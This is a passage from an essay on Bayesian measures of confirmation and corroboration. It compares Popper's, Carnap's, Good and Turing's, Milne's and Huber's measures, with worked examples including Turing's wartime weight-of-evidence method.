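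Popper was right that Carnap's terms are inconsistent, but the contradiction depends on treating "confirms" and "degree of confirmation" like "warm" and "warmer". Vincent shows that Carnap could have paired P(h|e) with a different yes-or-no concept by calling h "likely" when it is more probable than its negation. In the counterexample, h₂ is then likely and h₁ is not, which agrees with their probabilities. Every theorem about c still holds after this change, so Bar-Hillel and Kemeny were right that Popper's objection did not affect Carnap's mathematics.

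They were wrong to treat the whole dispute as verbal. Vincent points out that Carnap and Popper each offered his function as a measure of how rational it is to believe h given e, and the two functions give incompatible answers. Popper made this less clear by sometimes describing C as measuring the rationality of belief, while also denying that it measured the rationality of believing h to be true.

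When Carnap later distinguished firmness from increase in firmness, he accepted Popper's central point that support is not a probability. Kuipers (1999), in *The Success Theory of Confirmation*, credits Popper's arguments with convincing Carnap. But Carnap could draw this distinction without adopting C. The difference measure D, which subtracts one probability from another, gives +1/12 for h₁ and −1/12 for h₂, so it also matches the evidence's effect on each hypothesis. Like C, D can never exceed 1 − P(h).

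Kuipers argues that Popper's theory roughly corresponds to a Bayesian theory based on D, except that C can be positive for a theory whose prior is zero. Popper cared about this exception because he thought all universal laws have zero probability. However, *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that his measure cannot be applied if he was right about that.

### Whether boldness earns corroboration

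Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, objects that Popper's measure penalizes the bold theories Popper praised. When hypotheses predict a successful result equally well, the most probable one always scores highest. Suppose that several hypotheses all entail e, and that P(e) is 0.1. By Popper's simpler formula, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 scores 0.82, one with a prior of 0.05 scores 0.86 and one with a prior of 0.1 scores 0.90. A bold hypothesis does have a higher maximum score, but it reaches this maximum only when the evidence proves it, and a measure of corroboration is no longer needed at that point.

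Popper defended this feature in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. He argues that if scientists have tested only the optical part of Maxwell's theory, the theory is less well corroborated than Fresnel's, because the rest of it might fail its first test. Once the electromagnetic part passes a severe test, Maxwell's theory becomes better corroborated than Fresnel's.

His simpler formula can produce this result. Suppose Fresnel's theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and Maxwell's 0.01, and both entail an optical result whose probability is 0.2. Suppose also that the optical and electromagnetic results have a joint probability of 0.03 overall, 0.2 if Fresnel's theory is true, and 1 if Maxwell's is.

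| Successful tests | C for Fresnel's theory | C for Maxwell's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Optical only | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Optical and electromagnetic | 0.81 | 0.95 |

So a bold theory can gain more corroboration by making risky predictions that succeed. This answers Sprenger's objection when one theory is part of another. It works less well when two rivals predict the same result and neither contains the other. C is still higher for the more probable rival, even if neither has an untested addition that would justify a lower score.

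Sprenger then asks whether a better formula could avoid the problem. He assumes that corroboration depends only on P(e|h), P(e) and P(h), a condition he calls Formality. He also wants a hypothesis's content to be able to count in its favour. Consider cases in which two hypotheses, each with a prior no higher than 1/2, raise the probability of e to the same value. Weak Informativity requires that in at least one such case the less probable hypothesis scores no lower than the other. Strong Informativity requires that in at least one such case it scores higher. Both conditions are modest, since neither requires that boldness raise a hypothesis's score in general.

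Both of his theorems show that these demands conflict with plausible conditions about predictive success. The first uses the Weak Law of Likelihood, which applies to two hypotheses that cannot both be true. Under this law, h₁ must score higher than h₂ if e is at least as probable given h₁ as given h₂, and no more probable given not-h₁ than given not-h₂, with a difference in at least one of these comparisons. No measure that satisfies Formality can satisfy both this law and Weak Informativity.

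For example, suppose h₁ has a prior of 0.4 and h₂ a prior of 0.2, and each gives e a probability of 0.9. The remaining possibilities, with a total prior of 0.4, give e a probability of 0.1. If h₁ is false, e has a probability of 0.37, but if h₂ is false, e has a probability of 0.5, because the more probable h₁ might still be true. The law therefore requires a higher score for h₁, although the two hypotheses predict e equally well. The same is true whenever two such hypotheses differ only in their priors. By Formality, the same ordering holds in every other case with the same three probabilities, so a lower prior always means a lower score.

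The second theorem replaces the Weak Law of Likelihood with two other conditions:

- Screened-Off Evidence: adding a completely irrelevant result to the evidence does not change the score. For example, a study of whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise gains nothing from a record of which days the laboratory was busy.
- Irrelevant Conjunctions: if h entails e, adding an untested and irrelevant claim to h does not raise its score. An interference pattern that corroborates the wave theory of light does not corroborate "the wave theory is true and the chicken came before the egg" any better.

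Together with Formality, these conditions rule out Strong Informativity. Adding irrelevant evidence multiplies P(e|h) and P(e) by the same factor, so by Screened-Off Evidence the score depends on them only through their ratio. Any case of support therefore has the same score as one with the same ratio and prior in which h entails e. There, adding an irrelevant claim to h lowers its prior, and by Irrelevant Conjunctions this cannot raise the score. So a lower prior alone can never raise the score.

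The second theorem is more damaging for Popper, because Sprenger derives both of its conditions from Popper's own desiderata. The first theorem needs the Weak Law of Likelihood for hypotheses with unequal priors, but Sprenger derives the law from those desiderata only for equal priors. One could also reject the law for unequal priors, because if corroboration should reflect how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, two hypotheses that predict it equally well could reasonably tie. Popper's E gives them the same score, and so satisfies Weak Informativity along with both conditions of the second theorem. Kuipers calls measures of this kind "pure" and prefers them. But E never ranks the less probable hypothesis higher, so it does not satisfy Strong Informativity.

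Sprenger thinks it would be arbitrary to give up one of the conditions, and he sees no useful way to split corroboration into several concepts. He would rather give up Formality instead. His example is the hypothesis that a success rate is exactly 50%, tested on a sample in which 53% of the trials succeed. Measures like Popper's compare the hypothesis with an average of all the alternatives, including success rates near 0% and 100%, which the sample makes implausible. Sprenger suggests comparing it with the best-performing alternative. A later chapter, *Hypothesis Tests and Corroboration*, repeats the two theorems and sets out axioms for a replacement concept.

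*Popper's Falsification and Corroboration from the Statistical Perspectives* (2021) proposes using likelihood, P(e|h), which is not a probability of h. Popper had already considered the plain likelihood and found it too crude. For example, the hypothesis that the next throw of a die will be a six has a likelihood of 1 whether the evidence is that the throw is even, above four, or merely not a two. Popper's simpler formula gives 0.38, 0.57 and 0.10 for these three cases, because it takes into account how probable each result was before the evidence came in.

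Sprenger's suggestion avoids that objection by taking the alternatives to h into account, but it makes corroboration depend on how someone divides those alternatives. Testing h against not-h as a whole can give a different result from testing it against the separate hypotheses that make up not-h, even with the same evidence.

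## How did Good and Turing define the weight of evidence?

I. J. Good measured support by the Bayes factor, P(e|h)/P(e|not-h), and called its logarithm the weight of evidence, L. He learned the idea from Alan Turing, who was using it to break German naval ciphers in 1941, thirteen years before Popper's note on degree of confirmation.

### Turing's factor

During the war, Turing headed the section of Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, that worked on the German navy's Enigma machine. The machine used three wheels from a set of eight, and the 336 possible arrangements were too many for the codebreakers' equipment to search. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, describes Banburismus, Turing's statistical method for shortening the search by identifying the right-most wheel. Good arrived in May 1941, as the section was starting to use the method, and became Turing's main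 statistical assistant.

The codebreakers had to combine many individually weak clues. Turing explains how in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (written during the war; typeset edition 2015). His "factor principle" is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, and his "factor" is what later writers named the Bayes factor. He illustrates the principle with invented statistics about the cause of a man's death. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4. Turing then introduces three facts about the man.

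| Evidence | Share of heart-failure deaths | Share of other deaths | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| All three | 1/7.5 | 1/480 | 64 | 18.1 |

Turing assumes that the three facts are independent among men who die of heart failure, and also among men who die of other causes. The factors then multiply to 64, and the odds on heart failure rise from 1:4 to 16:1.

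A real cipher could involve thousands of factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them. His unit, the ban, is the weight of a factor of 10. A deciban is a tenth of that, a factor of about 1.26. The prior odds of 1 to 4 count as −6 decibans, and adding 18.1 gives 12.1, which is again about 16 to 1. The word "ban" comes from Banbury, the town that supplied the printed sheets on which the staff recorded their scores. Good could not reveal this in his 1950 book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. According to Zabell, Good wrote only that Turing had suggested borrowing the decibel from acoustics.

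Turing used prior probabilities even when he had to guess them. In another of his examples, three messages of a new kind all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guesses that the chance of a rule requiring this is 1 in 5 million. Without a rule, the chance that all three messages would have this pair in those positions is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The odds that there is a rule are therefore about 60 to 1. The prior is largely guesswork, but any colleague could check the calculation of the factor. However, the factor is reliable only if we correctly describe what would happen if the theory were false. Turing adds that his argument is "to some extent fallacious", because a fixed rule and pure chance are not the only possibilities. For example, VG might stand for a common pair such as TH.

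Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already published the formula in 1921. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* argues that Turing used only likelihood ratios, not "real" Bayes factors. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, agrees that most of the wartime hypotheses were simple, meaning that each fixed the probability of the data, but recalls that some were not. He credits Turing with the name "factor" and with seeing the value of a named unit. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878 for something close to L, though Good changed his mind more than once about how close.

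### Good's derivation

Good worked on the idea in his 1950 book and in papers of 1960 and 1968. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey published in 1985, derives the formula from three assumptions:

1. The weight of evidence depends only on P(e|h) and P(e|not-h). It is some function f of these two numbers.
2. The posterior probability depends only on the weight of evidence and the prior. It is some function g of these two.
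3. Weights add up. The weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

Write x for the prior P(h), y for P(e) and z for the posterior P(h|e). By Bayes' theorem, P(e|h) is yz/x and P(e|not-h) is y(1 − z)/(1 − x). The first two assumptions then give

z = g{f[yz/x, y(1 − z)/(1 − x)], x},

which must hold for all possible values of x, y and z. If y changes while x and z stay fixed, both likelihoods change in the same proportion and the posterior does not change at all. Suppose, for example, that one piece of evidence has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 and another has 0.2 and 0.1. Both double the odds on h, so from any given prior they lead to the same posterior. If a greater weight always led to a higher posterior, the two would have to have the same weight. In general, f can then depend only on the ratio P(e|h)/P(e|not-h), and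 it must increase with that ratio.

The argument must assume that a greater weight leads to a higher posterior, or make another assumption with the same effect. Otherwise f could give the two pieces of evidence different weights, and g could convert both weights into the same posterior. Good's proof also assumes that the functions are continuous, meaning that they have no jumps. Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, report the objection that continuity requires probabilities to take every value in an interval, whereas in a simple case such as drawing from a known urn they take only certain values. The objection affects Good's proof more than his result, since Crupi and colleagues derive measures based on the same ratio from axioms that do not mention continuity.

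The third assumption leads to the logarithm. Bayes factors multiply, so if weights are to add, f must turn products into sums. Only a logarithm does this, and the choice of base only sets the unit. Hence

L = log[P(e|h)/P(e|not-h)].

Of the three assumptions, only the first excludes the difference measure D = P(h|e) − P(h) and the log-ratio measure R = log[P(h|e)/P(h)]. Both satisfy the second, because anyone who knows the prior and either D or R can calculate the posterior. Both also satisfy the third, as Good acknowledges, because they are additive. The total rise in probability is the rise from the first piece of evidence plus the further rise from the second, and the logarithms of the ratios add in the same way. But both measures violate the first assumption because they depend on the prior. In the disease test, the same positive result gives different values of D and R for the two groups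 of women.

| Prior probability of disease | Posterior | D | P(h\|e)/P(h) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 10 |

Where the disease is common, the positive result counts for more by D and for less by R. By L it counts the same.

Good assumes, with little argument, the premise that excludes D and R. He writes of a trial that he "cannot see how anything can be relevant" except the probability of the evidence given guilt and its probability given innocence. This is persuasive for a fingerprint expert, whose report should not depend on how much the police already suspected the accused. It is less persuasive for a juror who asks how far the fingerprint has changed the probability of guilt, because that change, which Carnap calls the increase in firmness, depends on the starting probability.

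Good stated the condition more openly in his earlier work. The summary of Good (1960) describes weight of evidence as one of several possible measures of corroboration, and as essentially unique "if probabilities of hypotheses are not to appear explicitly in the formula". By 1985 he was calling it the correct measure and complaining that philosophers were slow to adopt it. But the prior of h disappears from the formula only if P(e|not-h) can be determined without it. The statistician Herman Rubin objected that such a probability is not well defined when the hypothesis is composite, meaning it covers alternatives that give e different probabilities.

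### The loaded die and Turing's theorem

Good illustrates the measure with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has a probability of 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so it doubles the odds on "loaded", a weight of evidence of 3 decibans. Any other result has a probability of 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5, a weight of about −1 deciban.

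Ten sixes in twenty throws therefore give about 30 − 10 = 20 decibans in favour of "loaded". If one die in a thousand is loaded, the odds that this one is loaded start at about −30 decibans and end at about −10, which is a probability of about 0.1. The evidence is strong, but the die is still probably fair. A fair die would show ten or more sixes only about once in 1,670 sets of twenty throws, and treating that figure as the strength of the evidence would overstate it more than tenfold.

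Turing noticed that when a hypothesis is false, the expected factor in its favour is exactly 1. Suppose the die is in fact fair. The average factor in favour of "loaded" on one throw is

1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

The general proof is just as short. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of an experiment. To find the average factor for h when h is false, multiply the factor for each result by the probability of that result given not-h, and add:

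Σ P(eᵢ|not-h) × P(eᵢ|h)/P(eᵢ|not-h) = Σ P(eᵢ|h) = 1.

The probabilities given not-h cancel. What remains is the probability of every possible result given h, and these add up to 1. (If h allows a result that not-h rules out, the average is below 1.)

Most results lower the odds on a false hypothesis, but occasional misleading ones raise them enough to keep the average factor at 1. In two throws of a fair die, the factor for "loaded" is 0.64 in 25 cases out of 36, 1.6 in ten cases and 4 in one case, and the average is again 1. The theorem also limits how often evidence can be badly misleading. Since factors are never negative and average 1, a false hypothesis can receive a factor of 100 or more at most one time in 100.

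On average, the weight of evidence favours the true hypothesis. Each throw of a fair die adds an average of −0.31 decibans to the weight for "loaded", and each throw of a loaded die adds an average of +0.36. Turing proved that the expected weight in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, and that it is zero only if the experiment is irrelevant. He used such averages to judge in advance how well Banburismus would work. Good adds in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* that Turing saw how to estimate the number of trials needed to reach a chosen threshold. Reaching 20 decibans with the loaded die would take about 56 throws on average.

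In the 1985 survey, Good takes the result about expected weight as confirmation that L is the right definition. The result does show that L behaves sensibly, but it gives no reason to prefer L to D or R, because the expected support for a true hypothesis is never negative under any of the three measures.

Turing also calculated how much the weight varies around its average. He assumed that it follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that usually results from adding many small independent quantities. The standard deviation, in decibans, is then about three times the square root of the average. If an experiment should yield an average of 16 decibans in favour of the true hypothesis, which is a factor of 40, there is a one-in-six chance that it will yield less than 4, a factor of only 2.5. There is about a one-in-740 chance that it will favour the wrong hypothesis by a factor of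 more than 100. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics".

### Corroboration and explanatory power

In his 1960 paper, Good tried to sharpen Popper's work by separating corroboration from explanatory power. He concluded that any measure of explanatory power that meets his conditions must be an increasing or decreasing function of log[P(e|h)/P(e)], which he called the amount of information that e provides about h. This is the log-ratio measure R. In his 1950 book, he had used "amount of information" as another name for weight of evidence, so distinguishing the two terms was new for him too.

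Good shows that the weight of evidence for h is the amount of information about h minus the amount about not-h. For the positive disease test, this is 0.96 − (−0.04) = 1 ban.

R and L compare Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories of light differently. With the same figures as before, Fresnel's theory has a prior of 0.1, Maxwell's has 0.01, and both entail an optical result whose probability is 0.2. Each theory multiplies the probability of the result by five, so by R they explain it equally well and score 7.0 decibans. By L, the result gives Fresnel's theory 9.5 decibans and Maxwell's only 7.2, because if Maxwell's theory is false, Fresnel's may still be true and entail the result. The untested electromagnetic part of Maxwell's theory therefore lowers its corroboration without affecting how well it explains the optical result. Popper had added a factor to his measure E for the same reason. Without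 that factor, E always ranks cases in the same order as R, so it is consistent with Good's conclusion about explanatory power.

Good dismissed Popper's claim to have discovered that degree of corroboration cannot be a probability. He wrote in the 1985 survey that a dozen British cryptanalysts had taken this for granted eighteen years before Popper made the claim in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He also maintained that their measure satisfied Popper's desiderata.

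L satisfies most of Popper's desiderata as they stand, but not his rule that corroboration can never exceed the content of h, 1 − P(h). In his reply to critics, Good said that L "essentially" satisfies the desiderata, for example if one replaces Popper's limits of −1 and +1 with minus and plus infinity.

This change removes a feature Popper cared about, a maximum that depends on how informative the hypothesis is. Suppose that ticket 1 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The evidence proves both "ticket 1 wins" and "one of the first 999 tickets wins", so L is infinite for both. Popper's measure gives the first 0.999 and the second 0.001, because the second rules out only one ticket.

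A measure with Popper's limits was already available. Two years before Popper's note, Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952), in *Degree of Factual Support*, had tried to define how far the known facts support a hypothesis. Their conditions led them to

F = [P(e|h) − P(e|not-h)] / [P(e|h) + P(e|not-h)].

F has the same form as Popper's E, with P(e|not-h) in place of P(e). It runs from −1, when e refutes h, to +1, when e proves it. Dividing the top and bottom by P(e|not-h) gives (B − 1)/(B + 1), where B is the Bayes factor, so F and L always rank cases in the same order. (With natural logarithms, F is the hyperbolic tangent of L/2.) But F is not additive. One six from the die gives a score of 1/3 in favour of "loaded", and two sixes give 3/5 instead of 2/3. The choice between F and L is therefore a matter of convenience unless the scores need to be additive.

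Kemeny and Oppenheim also distinguished factual support from credibility, and illustrated the difference with general relativity, which entails that gravity bends light. Before 1919 nobody had observed this, so the bending of light had very little factual support, while general relativity already had much more. But a physicist who gave the theory a credibility of 80% had to give the bending of light at least 80%, because the theory entails it. Support for a theory therefore does not carry over to everything it entails. Kemeny knew this distinction well when he reviewed Popper's note, which helps to explain why he saw Popper's quarrel with Carnap as one about words.

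### Good's objection to the difference measure

The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested D and the ratio P(h|e)/P(h) as measures of support in 1982. Good objected that D is 1/4 both for a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and for a rise from 3/4 to 1, although the first leaves plenty of room for doubt and the second is proof. L is 4.8 decibans for the first and infinite for the second. Good added that the same increase of 1/4 is impossible from 0.9, because it would give a probability of 1.15.

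The impossible case is a weak objection to D. D can never give a score of 1/4 to a hypothesis whose prior is 0.9, but Popper's content condition required a ceiling of this kind. The comparison between 3/4 and certainty is a stronger objection, because many people think that proving a hypothesis differs in kind from making it more probable. Someone who measures support by change in confidence can still reply that confidence has risen by the same amount in both cases. Good says that a similar objection applies to the ratio. The ratio treats doubling a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as doubling it from 0.5 to 1, which seems harder to defend.

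### Seidenfeld's objection

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, commenting on Good's survey, asked what use the weight of evidence is. He argued that we cannot use it to decide when to adopt a belief, because it can lead to opposite conclusions about hypotheses that the evidence has made equivalent.

In his example, two trials each have a probability of 1/2 of succeeding, but they usually have different outcomes. Both succeed with probability 0.05, both fail with probability 0.05, and exactly one succeeds with probability 0.9. Let h₁ be "both trials succeed", h₂ "the second trial succeeds" and e "the first trial succeeds". Once e is known, h₁ is true exactly when h₂ is true.

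| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: both trials succeed | 1/19 | 19/9 | 1/9 |
| h₂: the second trial succeeds | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The evidence is worth 3.2 decibans in favour of h₁ and 9.5 against h₂. Seidenfeld concluded that, given everything we know, e is evidence both for and against the same belief. He added that Popper had raised a similar worry about measures based on increases in probability, and he therefore doubted that L met Popper's desiderata.

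Good replied that the two hypotheses have equal posterior odds, as equivalent hypotheses should. Before e was known, they were not equivalent and had very different odds, so e had to move those odds in opposite directions to make them equal. He thought Seidenfeld had confused the weight that e provides with the weight it provides when e is already given. The second weight is zero for both hypotheses, because counting the same evidence again adds nothing.

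This answers the charge of incoherence. D and R also give h₁ a positive score and h₂ a negative one, so the example does not count against L in particular. Only firmness must be the same for both hypotheses, and it is, since each ends with a probability of 0.1. But Seidenfeld was right that nobody can decide what to believe from the weight of new evidence alone, and Good did not dispute this. When Seidenfeld asked what to do with the weight of evidence, Good said to add it to the prior log odds, and then to combine the resulting odds with utilities, the values of the possible outcomes, to make a decision.

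### Keynes's weight

Seidenfeld also contrasted Good's definition with an older one by Keynes, who used "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability* for the total amount of relevant evidence, whichever side it favours. Weight in this sense increases with every relevant observation, while the probability may rise, fall or stay the same. Keynes thought it might help in deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act, but he found the problem confusing and was unsure how much the idea mattered.

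With the die, one six and three other results are together worth almost exactly zero decibans, because the six cancels the rest. A hundred sixes and 310 other results also come to less than one deciban. Good's weight is practically the same in both cases, but Keynes's is far greater in the second. Popper made a similar point with his example of a penny tossed a million times.

Good called Keynes's idea a "crummy concept" and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. He pointed out that in ordinary English the weight of evidence can favour one side, which makes sense only for a balance. He still proposed a way to measure Keynes's version, by adding up the weights of the individual pieces of evidence and ignoring their signs. By this rule, one six and three other results come to about 6 decibans. But the total depends on how the evidence is divided, and treating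 the four throws as a single piece gives almost zero.

Good conceded that the weight of evidence is only a stand-in for utility when deciding whether to stop gathering evidence. A judge who puts the odds of guilt or innocence at a million to one will close the case, because further evidence is unlikely to be worth the time it would take to hear.

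## Why did Milne call the log ratio the one true measure of confirmation?

Good treated the log ratio R as a measure of explanatory power and kept L for corroboration. Peter Milne thought R measured confirmation itself. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, set out five conditions that any measure of confirmation should plausibly meet and argued that only R meets them all.

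R compares the posterior with the prior by division:

R = log[P(h|e)/P(h)] = log[P(e|h)/P(e)].

The two forms are equal because both fractions come to P(h and e)/[P(h) × P(e)]. In the disease test, the positive result made illness 9.2 times as probable, and a positive result is also 9.2 times as probable for an ill woman as for a woman picked at random (0.9/0.0981).

The measure predates Milne. Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, credit the ratio P(h|e)/P(h) to Keynes's *Treatise* of 1921. Charles Hamblin proposed a logarithmic version in 1955, in work on information theory, and J. L. Mackie and Paul Horwich later used the ratio too. Milne added an argument meant to rule out every alternative.

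### The five conditions

The conditions apply to a measure C(h, e). In them, f and g are further pieces of evidence, t is another hypothesis, and Cₑ is the same measure once e is part of the background knowledge.

1. C(h, e) is positive if P(h|e) is above P(h), negative if it is below, and zero if the two are equal.
2. C(h, e) is a function of the probabilities, conditional and unconditional, of the statements that "and", "or" and "not" can build from e and h. There are at most sixteen such statements.
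3. If P(e) = P(f) and P(e|h) < P(f|h), then C(h, e) ≤ C(h, f). If P(e|h) = P(f|h) and P(e) < P(f), then C(h, e) ≥ C(h, f).
4. C(h, e and f) − C(h, e and g) depends only on C(h, e) and on Cₑ(h, f) − Cₑ(h, g). If C(h, e and f) = 0, then C(h, e) + Cₑ(h, f) = 0.
5. If P(e|h) = P(e|t), then C(h, e) = C(t, e).

Condition 1 makes confirmation an increase in firmness. Condition 2 lets the measure depend only on probabilities, which excludes factors such as the sincerity that Popper asked of a test. Under condition 3, evidence counts for more when h makes it more probable, and for less when it was probable anyway. Condition 4 is about combining evidence. Suppose a doctor has one test result and could order either test A or test B next. The difference in total support between adding A's result and adding B's must depend only on the support from the first result and on the difference between the support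 A and B would each give once that result is known. If two results together leave the probability of h unchanged, the second must exactly cancel the support from the first. Condition 5 requires evidence to give equal support to any two hypotheses that make it equally probable.

Condition 5 rules out both D and L. D meets the other four conditions, as is easy to check, and Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, reports Fitelson's observation that L does too. For example, suppose one of ten office workers has taken a file, and each is equally likely to be the thief. One works in accounts, four in sales and five elsewhere. The evidence is that the thief works in accounts or sales. "The thief is in accounts" and "the thief is in sales" both entail this evidence, so both give it a probability of 1.

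| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | R (decibans) | D | L (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief is in accounts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| The thief is in sales | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.8 |

Milne defended condition 5 as a weak consequence of the likelihood principle, which many statisticians accept. Roughly, the principle is that the likelihoods contain all the information that data provide about a set of hypotheses. But Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, shows that people use the name for two different claims. One is that two sets of data support each rival hypothesis equally if the likelihoods from one set are a fixed multiple of those from the other. Steel finds a compelling argument for this claim, which starts from the fact that the two sets of data lead to the same posterior probabilities. Allan Birnbaum's 1962 theorem,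 which derived the likelihood principle from less controversial assumptions, also uses this version. D, R and L all satisfy this version.

The other claim, which is the same as condition 5, concerns one set of data and two hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the posteriors is the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. If the likelihoods are equal, any difference between the posteriors comes from the priors and therefore from earlier information, so the new evidence seems to support both hypotheses equally. Steel concludes that there is no compelling argument for or against this claim.

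In the office, "sales" is four times as probable as "accounts" both before and after the evidence, so the evidence does not seem to have favoured either over the other. But it follows that they are equally supported only if we already measure support by ratios of probabilities. The odds on "sales" rise from 2:3 to 4:1, while those on "accounts" rise only from 1:9 to 1:4. The evidence has excluded five of the six people outside sales but only five of the nine outside accounts, and it is not obvious that we should ignore this difference when measuring support.

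### From the conditions to the logarithm

Huber's paper contains a version of Milne's proof, adapted to another measure. The argument for R runs as follows.

By condition 2, C depends only on P(e|h), P(e) and P(h), because these three determine all the other probabilities. Condition 5 removes P(h) because it requires two hypotheses with different priors but the same likelihood to receive the same score. So C is some function F(x, y) of x = P(e|h) and y = P(e). By condition 1, F is zero whenever x equals y.

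Let f be a second piece of evidence, and write z for P(f|h and e) and w for P(f|e). Probabilities multiply, so the support from both pieces together is F(xz, yw). Suppose e is the fact that a fair coin landed heads, which is irrelevant to h and to f. Then x and y are both 1/2, and e contributes nothing, just as if it had been certain all along. By condition 4, what f adds depends on e only through e's own contribution, so f adds the same amount in both cases, and F(z/2, w/2) = F(z, w). Other irrelevant evidence can multiply z and w by any other factor without changing the support, so F depends only on the ratio of its two arguments, and C is a function H of P(e|h)/P(e).

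The two pieces of evidence can also arrive in either order. Together with conditions 3 and 4, this leads to

H(rs) = H(r) + H(s) + k × H(r) × H(s),

where r and s are the ratios for the two pieces of evidence and k is a constant. Suppose e doubles the probability of h and f then halves it again. The total support is zero, so the last part of condition 4 requires H(2) + H(1/2) = 0. The equation then reduces to k × H(2) × H(1/2) = 0. Neither score is zero, so k must be. This leaves H(rs) = H(r) + H(s), and given condition 3 only a logarithm behaves in this way.

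If k could be 1, the ratio minus one, P(h|e)/P(h) − 1, would also be possible. It gives +1 for the doubling and −1/2 for the halving, which do not cancel, but it ranks all cases in the same order as R. The requirement that scores cancel therefore determines only the scale, and condition 5 determines the ranking.

Fitelson objected that Milne's proof relies on theorems about continuous functions. Others made the same objection to Good's proof. Huber replies that a measure of confirmation should apply to every probability function, not just one. Even a fixed, finite set of statements has infinitely many possible probability functions, so the measure still covers infinitely many cases. Huber grants that Milne also assumes the possible scores fill a whole interval, and leaves open whether this is reasonable.

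The objection may not matter much, because R can also be derived another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem about measures that depend only on the probabilities of h and e and that rise with the posterior of any given hypothesis. Such a measure ranks cases by P(h|e)/P(h) if and only if it obeys the law of likelihood, which says that e supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the first gives e a higher probability than the second does. Requiring the scores to add up then gives R. The law is a stronger form of condition 5, so this derivation also depends on the idea behind that condition.

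### Huber's variation

Huber changed Milne's conditions slightly, comparing P(e|h) with P(e|not-h) instead of P(e), and obtained L rather than the log ratio. The change makes no difference to some of the conditions. Condition 1, for example, has the same content in either form, because e is more probable given h than it is overall exactly when it is more probable given h than given not-h.

Huber changes condition 5 so that C(h, e) equals C(t, f) if P(e|h) = P(f|t) and P(e|not-h) = P(f|not-t). The same proof, with P(e|not-h) in place of P(e), then shows that L is the only measure that meets the conditions. R meets all of Huber's conditions except the new condition 5, just as L meets all of Milne's except the original.

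In the office example, Huber's condition does not require equal support for the two hypotheses. If the thief is not in accounts, the probability of the evidence is 4/9, since four of the other nine people work in sales. If the thief is not in sales, it is 1/6. L therefore gives "sales" more support, because the evidence is less probable if "sales" is false than if "accounts" is false.

Neither version is clearly the better argument. Each assumes the premise that excludes its main rival, and Huber's premise closely resembles Good's assumption that only P(e|h) and P(e|not-h) matter. R and L suit different comparisons. When we compare hypotheses on the same evidence, P(e) is the same for all of them, so R ranks them by how well they predict the evidence, regardless of their priors. L has the advantage when we compare the same test in different populations because, unlike R, it does not change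 with how common the disease is.

Huber concludes that such proofs describe what each measure is sensitive to but cannot establish which we ought to use. He thinks that choice depends on what purpose confirmation serves. This leaves the word "one" in Milne's title unsupported, although the theorem is still valid.

### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

If h entails e, P(e|h) is 1 and R is −log P(e). Every hypothesis that entails e therefore gets the same score, however much else it contains, as we saw with Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories of light. This is more troubling when the extra content is unrelated to the subject. If Newton's theory entails that a comet will return in a certain year, so does "Newton's theory is true and there is life on Mars", and R assigns both the same support from the comet's return.

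The problem of irrelevant conjunction is older than R. On the hypothetico-deductive view, evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it, so it also confirms that hypothesis joined to any irrelevant claim c. Ken Gemes and Gerhard Schurz proposed changing the logic so that evidence supports only the parts of a theory that help to entail the evidence. Their remedies do not depend on which measure of confirmation is used.

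Most Bayesians instead accept that e supports "h and c", but say that it supports it less than h alone. For D this is easy to show when h entails e. The posterior of "h and c" is P(h and c)/P(e), so

D(h and c, e) = P(c|h) × D(h, e).

If c has a probability of 1/2 given h, the conjunction gets half the support. In 2002 Fitelson objected that this explanation doesn't use the irrelevance of c, since the formula holds even if c is closely connected with h. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition that does use it. If e supports h, and c is probabilistically independent of h, of e and of the two together, then e should support "h and c" less than it supports h, whether or not h entails e.

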